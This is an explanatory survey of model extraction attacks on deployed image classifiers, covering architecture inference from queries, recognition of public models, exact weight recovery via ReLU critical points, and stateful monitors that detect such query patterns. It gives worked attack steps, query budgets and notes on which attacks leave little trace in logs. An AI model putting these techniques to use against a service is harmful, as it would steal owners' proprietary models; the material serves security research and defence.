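# Reverse-engineering deployed image classifiers through queries, and detecting it from query patterns

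## What a deployed image classifier gives away

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Many owners keep their classifier on their own servers and sell access to it, so a client sends an image over the internet and gets an answer back for a small fee. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe this as the usual arrangement for cloud machine-learning services, whose interfaces expose only inputs and outputs. But every answer depends on what is inside the program, so someone who chooses images carefully and keeps the answers can infer some of what is hidden. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. The classifier under attack is the target classifier, and a query is one image sent to it, together with the answer it returns.

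Researchers were using queries to learn neural networks before commercial prediction services existed. Baum (1990), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm That Learns Two Hidden Unit Nets*, showed how to learn a tiny network partly by requesting its output at chosen inputs. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, tried the approach on random networks with 200 hidden units and found at least 197 of the units in each of five trials. They wanted a better way to train networks, not to steal them. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, introduced an attacker, a spammer who reverse-engineers a filter from its yes-or-no answers and only needs to learn enough to get a message through. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial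 services, and extracted copies that matched the originals on every input they tested.

### What the classifier computes

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, each made of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a number called its bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. This function is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer of ReLU neurons computes max(0, Ax + b), where x is the incoming list, A the table of weights and b the list of biases. The results become the input to the next layer.

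The ReLU makes the network piecewise linear, so its function consists of flat pieces joined along creases. The creases lie at critical points, which are inputs where the value entering some neuron's ReLU is exactly zero. Attacks that recover weights search for these points.

Networks built for images often use convolutions, in which each neuron takes input from only a small window of the picture, say 3 by 3 pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position. This greatly reduces the number of weights but doesn't change the basic arithmetic, since a convolution is still a table of weights with many entries equal to zero or to each other.

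The last layer has no ReLU and produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, where the probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. The label is the class with the largest probability.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) defines a network's architecture as the number of layers, the size of each, and any constraints on the weights. Training sets the values of the weights and biases. One network attacked in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) takes 3,072 inputs, passes them through hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 64 neurons, and returns 10 logits. Six numbers describe its layer sizes, but it has 935,370 weights and biases. Knowing the layer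 sizes does not reveal those values. Even the owner could not reproduce them by simply training again, because training involves random choices and ends at different weights each time.

### Five levels of answer

How much a query reveals depends first on what the owner chooses to send back. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five possible kinds of response, and later work has adopted the list. The table shows them for an invented classifier with four classes.

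| Answer | What the client receives for one image |
|---|---|
| Label only | cat |
| Label with its probability | cat 0.704 |
| Top few (here two) | cat 0.704, dog 0.259 |
| All probabilities | cat 0.704, dog 0.259, fox 0.035, car 0.002 |
| Raw logits | cat 4.0, dog 3.0, fox 1.0, car −2.0 |

A label-only ("hard-label") answer carries at most one bit when there are two classes, and at most about ten bits when there are a thousand. The label changes only when the image crosses a boundary between classes, so an attacker who slightly brightens one pixel and queries again will nearly always get the same label and learn almost nothing.

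When the classifier also returns the top label's probability, the same nudge shows how strongly that pixel counts towards "cat", because the probability shifts with almost any change to the image. If the answer includes the runner-up and its probability too, the attacker can compare the two classes directly, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. In the table, ln(0.704/0.259) is 1.0, which is 4.0 minus 3.0. The full list of probabilities gives every such difference, including those for classes with low probabilities. It doesn't reveal the overall level of the logits, since adding 10 to all four leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Raw logits include that level. For a classifier with only two classes, the three middle levels give the same information, since one probability fixes the other.

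Tramèr and colleagues measured how much access to probabilities helps an attacker recover the simplest kind of model, a linear two-class classifier with d input values. Each probability gives one linear equation in the d weights and the single bias, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. Their models needed 41 queries on average. The best method using only labels needed about 2,050, or fifty times as many, and for linear models with more than two classes the factor was about a hundred. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places did not affect the attack on multiclass models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using only labels.

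Some attacks gain little from the more informative outputs in this ranking. When Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy of a classifier with a thousand classes, the top five probabilities worked about as well as all thousand. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) found in *PRADA* that training on probabilities rather than labels alone barely improved how often a copy gave the target's label, but did help images prepared on the copy fool the target. Carlini and colleagues needed only labels for the most ambitious attack, recovering the 935,370 parameters of the network described above. Returning only labels is still worthwhile because it makes many attacks harder, but it does not guarantee that the weights are safe.

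### Facts, copies and weights

Attackers want different things, and success at one can mean failure at another.

An attacker's most modest aim is to learn facts about the design, such as the type of model, the number of layers or the training method. Tramèr and colleagues did this to Amazon's service. They guessed at details missing from the documentation, ran an extraction for each guess, and kept the guess whose result matched the service. These facts are useful in themselves and also help with other attacks, many of which assume that the attacker knows the architecture.

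A second kind of attacker wants a working copy of the target, which researchers call a "substitute" or "surrogate": a new model trained on the target's answers. The copy's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. Its agreement, or fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same label as the target, right or wrong.

A copy's accuracy can differ from its agreement with the target, which is the share of images that both label the same way. Suppose the target labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. If a copy also gets 90 right but makes its ten mistakes on other images, the two differ on twenty images, so agreement is 80%. Another copy that repeats all ten of the target's mistakes and adds two of its own has 88% accuracy and 98% agreement. A flawless classifier would have 100% accuracy and 90% agreement. In practice the two measures are often close. With 4,000 queries against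 a target trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues obtained a copy with 93.3% accuracy and 94.0% agreement.

Agreement also depends on the test images, so a single agreement figure means little unless those images are reported with it. In another experiment, the same researchers trained models repeatedly on the same answers, changing only the random choices in training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images and 60.2% on images of random pixels.

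The third aim is the exact weights. Taken literally it is unattainable, because different weights can compute the same function. Double all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU neuron, halve the weights coming out, and no answer changes. One can also reorder the neurons in a layer. The realistic target is a network that behaves identically, and Carlini and colleagues in their 2020 paper give the standard definition. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

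Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

This means that, for an input drawn at random from S, the two outputs differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting δ to zero requires this for essentially every input. This standard is far stricter than agreement because it compares numerical outputs instead of labels and usually takes S to be all possible inputs, natural-looking or not. On a network of about 100,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits, the 2020 attack reached a worst-case error of 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. It used roughly three million queries and had access to outputs at full numerical precision.

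### Why anyone would bother, and what it costs

The most obvious motive for copying a model is to stop paying for its predictions. In 2016, Google let model owners charge other users a minimum of $0.50 per thousand queries. Tramèr and colleagues calculated that extracting one of their two-class linear models from the service would cost less than ten cents, after which every prediction would be free.

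An attacker can gain more by stealing the model as a trade secret. Its owner has paid to collect training images, try out many designs and run the final training, and a thief avoids most of that cost. Such a thief wants an accurate copy, preferably without the original's mistakes.

Someone planning a further attack, usually with adversarial images, wants the classifier's mistakes too. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) defines an adversarial image as a slightly modified version x′ of a natural image x that the classifier labels differently: d(x, x′) < r and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where d measures distance, r is a small limit, and f gives the classifier's label. The limit has to be small enough that the true content stays the same, so a picture of a dog still shows a dog but gets a different label. A targeted adversarial image produces one particular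 wrong label, and a non-targeted one produces any wrong label.

An attacker can search for such an image by querying the target directly, or make it on a copy, whose weights are open to inspection, and then send it to the target. The second method often works because adversarial images tend to transfer between models trained for the same task. Knowing the target's design helps here, because images tend to transfer better when the copy has the same architecture. Juuti and colleagues paired targets and copies of five architectures on handwritten digits, and in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, fewer non-targeted images transferred than when the architectures matched.

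To make these gains, an attacker needs queries, may have to pay for them, and may need a stock of natural images to send. Price alone is a poor barrier. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the three million queries of the digit-reader attack would come to about $1,500, much less than the cost of training many commercial models. The attacker also risks detection, and a defender has more room to raise that risk than the other obstacles. If the service closes an account when it notices an attack, the attacker must open another, perhaps with a new phone number or credit card. Chen and colleagues measure their defence by how many accounts an attacker gets through before succeeding.

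### One query and many

Detection is difficult because a single query rarely proves that an attack is under way. An attacker training a copy may send only ordinary photographs, as Jagielski and colleagues did with images from a public collection. Even a doctored image is hard to recognise by itself, and Chen and colleagues note that defences that try to judge whether an individual input is adversarial have a poor record.

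Evidence of an attack lies in how the queries relate to each other. Suppose an attacker has one image that the target labels "cat" and another that it labels "dog", and queries the blend halfway between them. If the answer is "cat", a boundary must lie between the blend and the dog image, so the attacker next queries the midpoint of that half. Baum and Lang used this halving search. Twenty steps locate a boundary to within a millionth of the original distance. An honest client with an odd or blurred picture might send any one of these images, but the full sequence, with each step half the length of the last, is much harder to explain innocently.

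A defender therefore needs a monitor, a system that stores past queries and judges sequences of them. Papers call this "stateful" detection. Juuti and colleagues say their method ignores what any one query looks like and examines how successive queries relate.

Legitimate query sequences can look suspicious too. A car approaching a road sign sends many pictures of it, and a fixed security camera sends frames that barely differ. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, warn that a monitor that checks only for similar images may flag the camera. They suggest also checking whether each query depends on the classifier's earlier answers, as it does when someone is searching for an adversarial image but not when a camera sends its next frame.

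The clue works well for searches of that kind, but it does not cover every attack. The equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues uses random inputs chosen in advance, so no query depends on an earlier answer and an attacker can submit them all in a single batch. An attacker who trains a model on other data, uses it to prepare an adversarial image and submits only that image leaves no sequence of queries to detect. Chen and colleagues accept that their approach cannot detect this, and propose pairing it with a classifier trained to resist transferred images.

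## Inferring the architecture and training choices

Testing guesses about a classifier's design one at a time, as Tramèr and colleagues did, soon becomes impractical, because the number of guesses multiplies with each unknown design choice. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) predicted a dozen choices at once from about a hundred answers. They trained thousands of classifiers with known designs, sent them all the same images, and then trained another model, which they call a metamodel, to predict a classifier's design from its answers.

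### Building the metamodel

The networks in the main experiment classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. Oh and colleagues chose this task because each network takes only about five minutes to train. Each had two to four convolutional layers, then two to four fully connected layers, and a last layer with one output per digit.

The networks differed in twelve attributes. Eight describe the architecture: the function each neuron applies, the size of the convolution window, the number of layers of each kind, the total number of parameters, whether the classifier is one network or several combined, and whether it uses max-pooling or dropout. Max-pooling shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Two attributes describe the training procedure: the algorithm and the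 batch size, which is the number of images the algorithm processes before each change to the weights. The last two are how much MNIST data the network learned from and which part of the collection it came from.

These options combine in 18,144 ways. The researchers trained 10,000 networks, which took 40 days on a graphics processor, and discarded those with accuracy below 98%. Combining networks of identical design brought the collection to 11,282 classifiers. The researchers trained the metamodel on 5,000 of these and used another 1,000 as target classifiers.

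The simplest variant, kennen-o, changes nothing about the images. The attacker picks 100 digit images at random and sends them to every training network. Each answer consists of ten probabilities, so each network yields a list of 1,000 numbers. The metamodel, itself a small neural network, takes this list and makes twelve predictions. Training sets the metamodel's weights θ so as to

minimise over θ: E_f [ Σₐ L( mₐ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ); θ), yₐ ) ].

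Here f is a network from the training collection, x₁ to xₙ are the fixed images, yₐ is the true value of attribute a, and mₐ is the metamodel's prediction of it. L is a penalty that grows as the metamodel gives the true value a lower probability. The formula adds up the penalties for the twelve attributes and averages the total over the training networks. The attacker then sends the same 100 images to the target and feeds the resulting outputs to the trained metamodel.

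A second variant, kennen-i, needs no metamodel. It uses a single crafted image that makes a digit classifier reveal an attribute through the digit it names. For max-pooling, the attacker looks for an image that networks with max-pooling label "1" and networks without it label "0":

minimise over x: E_f [ L( f(x), yₐ ) ].

Unlike in ordinary training, the weights stay fixed and the attacker changes the pixels a little at a time to reduce the average penalty. Computing these changes requires access to the internals of the training networks, but not those of the target. Each image covers one attribute, which can have at most ten values because a digit classifier has only ten possible answers.

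The combined variant, kennen-io, minimises the kennen-o formula over the images as well as θ. It starts from a trained kennen-o metamodel, then alternates between adjusting the images and adjusting the metamodel.

### What the digit classifiers gave away

The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over the twelve attributes.

| Method | Queries | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
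| Guessing | none | none | 34.9% |
| kennen-o | 100 | Label only | 39.5% |
| kennen-o | 100 | Least likely digit only | 54.4% |
| kennen-o | 100 | All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| kennen-o | 100 | All probabilities | 73.4% |
| kennen-i | 1 per attribute | Label only | 52.7% |
| kennen-io | 100 | Scores | 80.1% |

The averages combine very different results for individual attributes. With probabilities, kennen-o detected dropout and max-pooling about 95% of the time. It identified which part of the data a network was trained on in 90.0% of cases, compared with 14.3% by chance. For batch size, its accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 33.3% by chance, and it could barely distinguish a single network from an ensemble.

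Accuracy fell by less than four points when the classifier returned the digits in order of likelihood without their probabilities. Rounding the probabilities would therefore probably do little against this attack, because it leaves most of that order intact. Much of the information is in the second most likely digit, and accuracy rose sharply once the answer included it.

The attack nearly failed when it used ordinary images and the classifier returned only the most likely digit for each. Accurate classifiers agree on that digit for almost every image, so their labels give the attack little to compare. The claim by Oh and colleagues that 100 single-label answers already reveal a great deal holds only when each answer is the least likely digit, which a service has no reason to return.

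Crafted images partly overcome this problem. With one image and a label-only answer, kennen-i correctly identified whether a network used max-pooling in 94.8% of cases and the size of its convolution window in 88.5%. Using labels for 100 natural images, kennen-o scored 58.8% and 49.9% on the same attributes, where random guessing gives 50%. The researchers suspect that a single image works well because both attributes concern how a network handles the spatial layout of an image.

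All these figures flatter the attacker, since the target came from the same pool as the training networks. In harder tests, the researchers kept some kinds of network out of the training set and measured how much of the advantage over guessing survived:

(accuracy in the harder test − chance) / (accuracy in the original test − chance).

When the metamodel had trained only on networks with two or three layers of each kind and the targets had four, kennen-io kept 80.7% of its advantage. When the targets used an unfamiliar training algorithm and a larger batch size, kennen-io kept 70.0% and kennen-o kept 64.2%. These scores exclude the attributes that differed, since a metamodel cannot predict a value absent from its training data. The metamodel's mistakes in the original test were sensible, in that it confused two layers with three more often than with four.

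### Photographs, and the value of knowing the family

Training thousands of networks on photographs would have taken too much computation, so for a more realistic test Oh and colleagues used 19 public classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. They tried to predict only which of five architecture families each classifier belonged to: SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet or DenseNet. In each trial, they held back one classifier per family as a target and trained kennen-o on the rest. It predicted the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 photographs and 94.8% with 1,000, against 20% by chance.

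They then measured how much predicting the target's family helps an attacker who makes adversarial images on other networks and sends them to the target. Images designed to fool one network from each family made the target mislabel 82.2% of the test photographs. Designing them for the predicted family raised this to 85.7%, close to the 86.2% for the true family. An attacker who could see the target's weights reached 100%.

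The 3.5-point gain was modest and uneven. Compared with the mixed approach, concentrating on the right family raised the error rate from 75% to 87% for ResNet targets and from 80% to 90% for DenseNet, but lowered it from 70% to 64% for SqueezeNet. The classifiers mislabelled roughly 30% to 40% of the unaltered photographs, so the attack accounts for only part of each error rate.

### Targets trained on unfamiliar data

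In the digit experiments, the attacker's networks and the target were all trained on MNIST. An outsider usually doesn't have the owner's training images, and *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this lowers accuracy. They trained a kennen metamodel on networks that had been trained on cartoons. It predicted attributes correctly about 80% of the time when the target had also been trained on cartoons, but only about 40% of the time, about the same as chance (39.8%), when the target had been trained on photographs or sketches of the same classes.

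One method assumes that the attacker knows only the target's list of classes. The attacker collects pictures of those classes in several styles and trains thousands of networks on each style. A generator network then converts each classifier's outputs into a shorter list of features, while discriminator networks, one per style, are trained to identify from those features which style the classifier learned from. The generator is trained to make the discriminators fail, so the features should reflect the classifier's design rather than its training pictures. A metamodel predicts the classifier's attributes from these features.

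This recovered some of the loss. With 100 queries and full probabilities, Li and colleagues predicted nine attributes with average accuracy of 48.7% to 52.4%, depending on which style they held back for the target. A kennen metamodel trained on the same mixture of styles got 43.3% to 47.5%. They also tried the method on small vision transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches and processes them with an architecture first developed for language. Average accuracy was 47.2%, against 27.9% by chance, but the method identified the number of transformer layers only 20.4% of the time, out of nine possibilities.

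Accuracy at that level improves an attacker's guesses about the network's design but does not reliably reveal the whole design, though even a partly correct one can help in training a copy. The method also requires a lot of computation. Preparing 13,000 small networks took about 45 days of processor time, and networks of the size that companies deploy would take far longer.

### Recognising a public model

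Many of these difficulties disappear if the owner started from a public model. The attacker can then download the likely candidates instead of training thousands of networks, and only has to identify which one the owner used. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) did this using only ordinary photographs and the labels returned for them. The study used 35 public ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 variants of them, made by methods such as removing weights, light retraining or compressing the input image.

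If the attacker already has every possible variant, they can first record how each candidate labels a large set of photographs. The attacker then sends the target the photograph expected to leave the fewest candidates, discards every candidate that disagrees with the answer, and repeats. This took at most five queries. When the target returned its top five classes, a single query identified 90% of the families (a family is one public model and its variants).

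An unknown variant calls for statistics instead. The attacker sends photographs on which the known models disagree most and notes whether the target labels each one correctly. The next step is to compare this record Z with the record Y of each known model, using the distance

D = 1 − I(Z, Y) / min( H(Z), H(Y) ).

I is the mutual information, which measures how much one record reveals about the other, and H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable a record is. Identical records have distance 0 and unrelated ones have distance 1. Maho and colleagues identified the right family in 81.3% of cases with 100 queries and 91.8% with 500. They had set the method to abstain when no known model was close enough, so that when the true family was missing from the list, it would wrongly name another at most 5% of the time.

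Label-only queries worked better on the ImageNet models than on the digit classifiers because the ImageNet models made more mistakes. A digit classifier with 99% accuracy makes too few mistakes to be recognised by them, whereas the ImageNet models got 15% to 30% of images wrong, each with its own pattern of errors. Maho and colleagues accept that their method cannot handle a nearly perfect classifier. If an owner has adapted a public model to a difficult task, returning only labels doesn't hide which model it was, but the method cannot identify a classifier trained from scratch.

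### Stealing a hyperparameter

Some training choices are numbers that the owner picks by trial and error, called hyperparameters. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, calculated one of them directly. Many training procedures look for the weights w that minimise

L(w) + λR(w),

where L is the error on the training data, R is a penalty that discourages large weights, and λ sets the balance between them. Finding a good λ can take many training runs. But at a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(w) + λ∇R(w) = 0. Writing b for ∇L(w) and a for ∇R(w), this gives one equation per weight and a single unknown, and the best fit is

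λ = −(aᵀb) / (aᵀa).

The calculation requires the training data, the training algorithm and the weights. An outsider rarely has all three, but a customer who uploads data to a training service might. Wang and Gong took the customer's role on Amazon's service, using a linear classifier and a table of bank records. They had Amazon train a model on 3% of their training data, bought 200 predictions, solved for the weights with the attack of Tramèr and colleagues, and computed λ. They then had Amazon train on the full set with that λ. The whole procedure cost $0.16 instead of $1.02, and the resulting model's accuracy was 0.92% lower in relative terms.

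This poses little threat to a deployed image classifier. Its training images are normally private, and the error in λ grows with the weights' distance from an exact minimum, which training large networks often doesn't reach. Wang and Gong tested small neural networks, but none of their datasets contained images.

### The evidence on current services

No one appears to have publicly shown that attribute inference works on a current commercial image service. The studies by Oh, Li, Maho and their colleagues all tested networks that the researchers had trained, downloaded or modified themselves. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues still present the 2017 method as the example of a metamodel attack, and warn that it weakens when the target's design differs greatly from those in the training set. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) also classifies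 models by their responses to a set of queries, but the models generate content instead of labelling images.

The kennen results suggest that scores carry traces of a network's design, but they probably don't indicate how much an attacker could learn from a modern service. Recognising a public model is the more practical danger, because it doesn't require much training and can use labels instead of scores. As part of exact extraction, attackers can also work out the structure of some networks from the geometry of the functions those networks compute.

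### What the queries look like in a log

A kennen-o attack appears in the log as about a hundred unaltered images. They needn't resemble one another, and because no query depends on an earlier answer, the attacker can send them in any order or over several weeks. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the queries would have cost five cents. A list of known attack images wouldn't help much with detection, because Oh and colleagues found that the attack's accuracy hardly changed when they drew a different random set.

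An attacker who crafts queries can send fewer of them or learn more from each, but the queries are much easier to notice. A kennen-i attack needs one image per attribute and kennen-io used a hundred, and these images are visibly unnatural. Oh and colleagues point out this trade-off and suggest that a well-chosen set of natural images would make a strong attack.

The public-model search comes close to that. Its short form leaves at most five ordinary, unrelated photographs in the log, which give a monitor almost no evidence that each was chosen using the previous answers. Identifying an unknown variant takes a few hundred photographs, selected because public models classify them differently, so the log may show an unusually large share of pictures that the target classifies with low confidence. An honest client with a collection of difficult photographs would leave a similar log.

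## Recovering exact weights from numerical scores

An attacker who has worked out a classifier's design still has to find its weights. If the service returns scores, the attacker can sometimes calculate the weights from them. For a linear classifier, this takes only school algebra.

### Solving a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the products and a bias β, and turns the total into a probability p:

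p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))).

Rearranging gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + β.

The attacker knows both x and p, so each query gives one linear equation in the d weights and β. An attacker therefore needs only d + 1 queries if the equations are linearly independent. When Tramèr and colleagues solved the equations, the probabilities from their copies differed from the originals by less than a billionth.

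With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, because each softmax probability depends on all the logits. Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically, adjusting a copy's weights until its probabilities matched the target's. One of their targets recognised the faces of 40 people and had 412,160 weights. They approximated it with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the training data. Reconstructing them by querying the target directly would have taken about twenty times as many queries.

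The same method copied small networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs. But the method is essentially ordinary training, which can produce weights that fit the target's answers fairly well without matching its weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, note that numerical outputs add constraints but do not reduce recovering a deep network to linear regression. To get exact weights, an attacker needs a way to isolate one neuron at a time.

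### Why the creases matter

Around almost any input to a ReLU network there is a small region in which no neuron's total changes sign, so none switches on or off. For a network with one hidden layer, the output in that region is

f(x) = A₂D(A₁x + b₁) + b₂.

A₁ and A₂ are the tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are the biases. D is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each active neuron (one whose total is positive) and zeros everywhere else. As long as D stays the same, the output changes at a constant rate in any given direction. Deeper networks have a table like D for each hidden layer, so they are also linear in patches.

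At the edge of a patch, one neuron switches and one entry of D changes. If the attacker measures the slope on both sides and subtracts, the contributions of all the other neurons cancel. For a neuron in the first layer, the difference is c·w, where w is the neuron's list of weights and c is an unknown number that depends on the later layers. The neuron's total, w·x + b, is zero at the edge, which gives the bias b on the same scale. The weights and bias, known up to this shared multiplier, are the neuron's signature.

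### Extracting a small network

In their 2020 attack, Carlini and colleagues recover the first hidden layer, use it to calculate the inputs to the second, and continue this way through the last layer. They borrowed the approach from codebreaking, where an analyst encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the differences spread through the cipher.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the main steps:

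f(x) = 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 5).

The attacker knows the layout but none of the numbers, and begins by looking for a critical point along a line, say from (0, 1) to (2, 1). Two neighbouring queries at each end give the slope there. At (0, 1) the output is 6 and rises by 1 for each unit of x₁. At (2, 1) it is 14 and rises by 7. The slopes differ, so the line must cross a crease. If it crosses only one, the crease lies where the two straight segments meet:

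6 + x₁ = 14 + 7(x₁ − 2).

The solution is x₁ = 1, with a predicted output of 7. A query at (1, 1) returns 7, which confirms the critical point. Any other answer would have meant the line had more than one critical point, and the attacker would have split the line and searched each part.

The next step is to measure how sharply the output bends at (1, 1). For a direction Δ and a small step ε, the second difference divided by the step is

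[ f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x) ] / ε.

The second difference, f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ) − 2f(x), is zero within a linear region because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other. At a critical point of a first-layer neuron, it equals c|w·Δ|. The table shows the measurements for ε = 0.1, with f(1, 1) = 7.

| Direction | Output one step forward | Output one step back | Second difference | Divided by ε |
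|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 6 |
| x₂ | 7.1 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 7.5 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 3 |

The second neuron is active at all these points, so its contribution cancels. The first two rows give 6 and 3, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. The weights have opposite signs, because the last row gives 6 − 3 = 3 rather than 6 + 3 = 9. The weights are therefore (2, −1), up to scale and overall sign. With these weights, the bias must be −1, because the neuron's total is zero at (1, 1).

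The next layer's weights can compensate for the unknown scale, but not for a wrong overall sign. Weights of (−2, 1) with a bias of 1 would produce the same crease and second differences, but the neuron would be active on the wrong side of the crease.

To determine the sign, the attacker moves away from (1, 1) in a direction that affects only this neuron. The other neuron's signature, measured at one of its own critical points, is (1, 1) up to a multiplier, so raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount leaves that neuron's total unchanged. The output is 7.9 at (1.1, 0.9) and still 7 at (0.9, 1.1). The neuron must therefore be active at (1.1, 0.9), where 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 is positive, so (2, −1) has the correct sign. The neuron's total there is 0.3 and it adds 0.9 to the output, so its output weight is 3.

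### Larger networks

In a deeper network, a line crosses creases from every layer, and the attacker can't tell at first which neuron produced each one. Carlini and colleagues calculate a first-layer signature at every critical point they find. Points from the same first-layer neuron should give the same signature, and the researchers expect points from deeper neurons to give inconsistent results, so they keep only the signatures that recur.

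Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any query, which are the inputs to the second layer. But the attacker can't set these inputs freely. On average, about half of them are zero at any point because the neurons producing them are inactive, and the weights attached to those inputs have no effect there. One critical point may therefore give the partial weights (a, b, 0, d, 0) and another (a, b, 0, 0, e). If the nonzero entries they share are in the same proportion, the attacker combines them into (a, b, 0, d, e) and looks for further points to fill in the third entry.

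Small numerical errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer can become 10⁻⁴ in the second, which is enough to prevent recovery of the third. To reduce the error, Carlini and colleagues locate many more critical points for each neuron and recalculate its weights from their positions. The final layer has no ReLU, so they can solve for its weights with linear algebra.

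Their largest target was the 100,480-parameter digit reader, which had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and a single output. Extracting it took about three million (2²¹·⁵) queries and less than an hour. For a network of the same shape, the earlier method of Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries, but its worst-case error was about 34, compared with 2⁻²⁵ for the newer method.

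Depth was a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. The deepest network the 2020 attack extracted had three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters. In most practical networks, some layer has more neurons than inputs, so the attacker can't change one neuron's total while holding the others still. In that case, the attack tries every combination of signs for the layer's neurons. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, but a layer of 256 has 2²⁵⁶, too many for any computer to try.

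### Progress since 2020

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with methods whose running time grows as a power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each one. In their main technique, the neuron wiggle, they started from a critical point and nudged the input in opposite directions, chosen to greatly change one neuron's total and affect the others less. The output should change more on the side where the neuron is active, because its ReLU blocks the change on the other side. Other neurons can obscure the difference, so they repeated the test at 200 critical points per neuron.

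They tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, but this did not extract the whole network. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment assumed the attacker already had the correct signatures.

When Foerster and colleagues implemented and tested both steps in 2024, the main obstacle was finding the signatures. According to Liu and colleagues, Foerster's team spent more than 36 hours on the fourth layer of a digit network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and recovered only 6 of that layer's neurons. For many networks, checking more critical points also did not make the signs more certain.

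Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two problems. The first is a shortage of independent measurements. If only two neurons are active in the first layer, an attacker who changes the input can vary the second layer in only two independent ways, even if three second-layer neurons are active. Many different signatures then fit the measurements equally well. In one network, only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points determined a unique signature. By comparing the possible signatures from pairs of points, they could use at least 90% of the critical points.

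The other problem is that an attacker may assign signatures from deeper neurons to the wrong layer, because these signatures can recur when two critical points share the same pattern of active neurons in the layers between. Liu and colleagues check for this by predicting where a crease should continue and querying the target there. A crease that has bent at a neuron they haven't yet recovered belongs to a deeper layer.

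With these corrections and a more reliable way to find signs, they extracted two networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone.

| Attack | Neurons in the hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 128 | 100,480 | 3 million | At most 2⁻²⁵ |
| Carlini and colleagues | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | At most 2⁻²³ |
| Liu and colleagues, digits | Eight layers of 8 | About 6,800 | 300 million | At most 0.003% on 75% of inputs |
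| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Eight layers of 8 | About 25,000 | 930 million | At most 0.04% on 74% of inputs |

For the CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output. This figure overstates how complete the recovery was, because about 98% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract. In later layers they recovered between 90% and 95%, and the missing weights matter for about a quarter of inputs. With layers of 16 neurons, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

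These layers are much narrower than those of a commercial image classifier, yet the attack was already expensive and slow. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 930 million queries would have cost about $465,000. Sending them one after another would take almost three years at a tenth of a second each, roughly the delay that Tramèr and colleagues measured on Amazon's service. Liu and colleagues consider numerical error the main remaining obstacle to full extraction.

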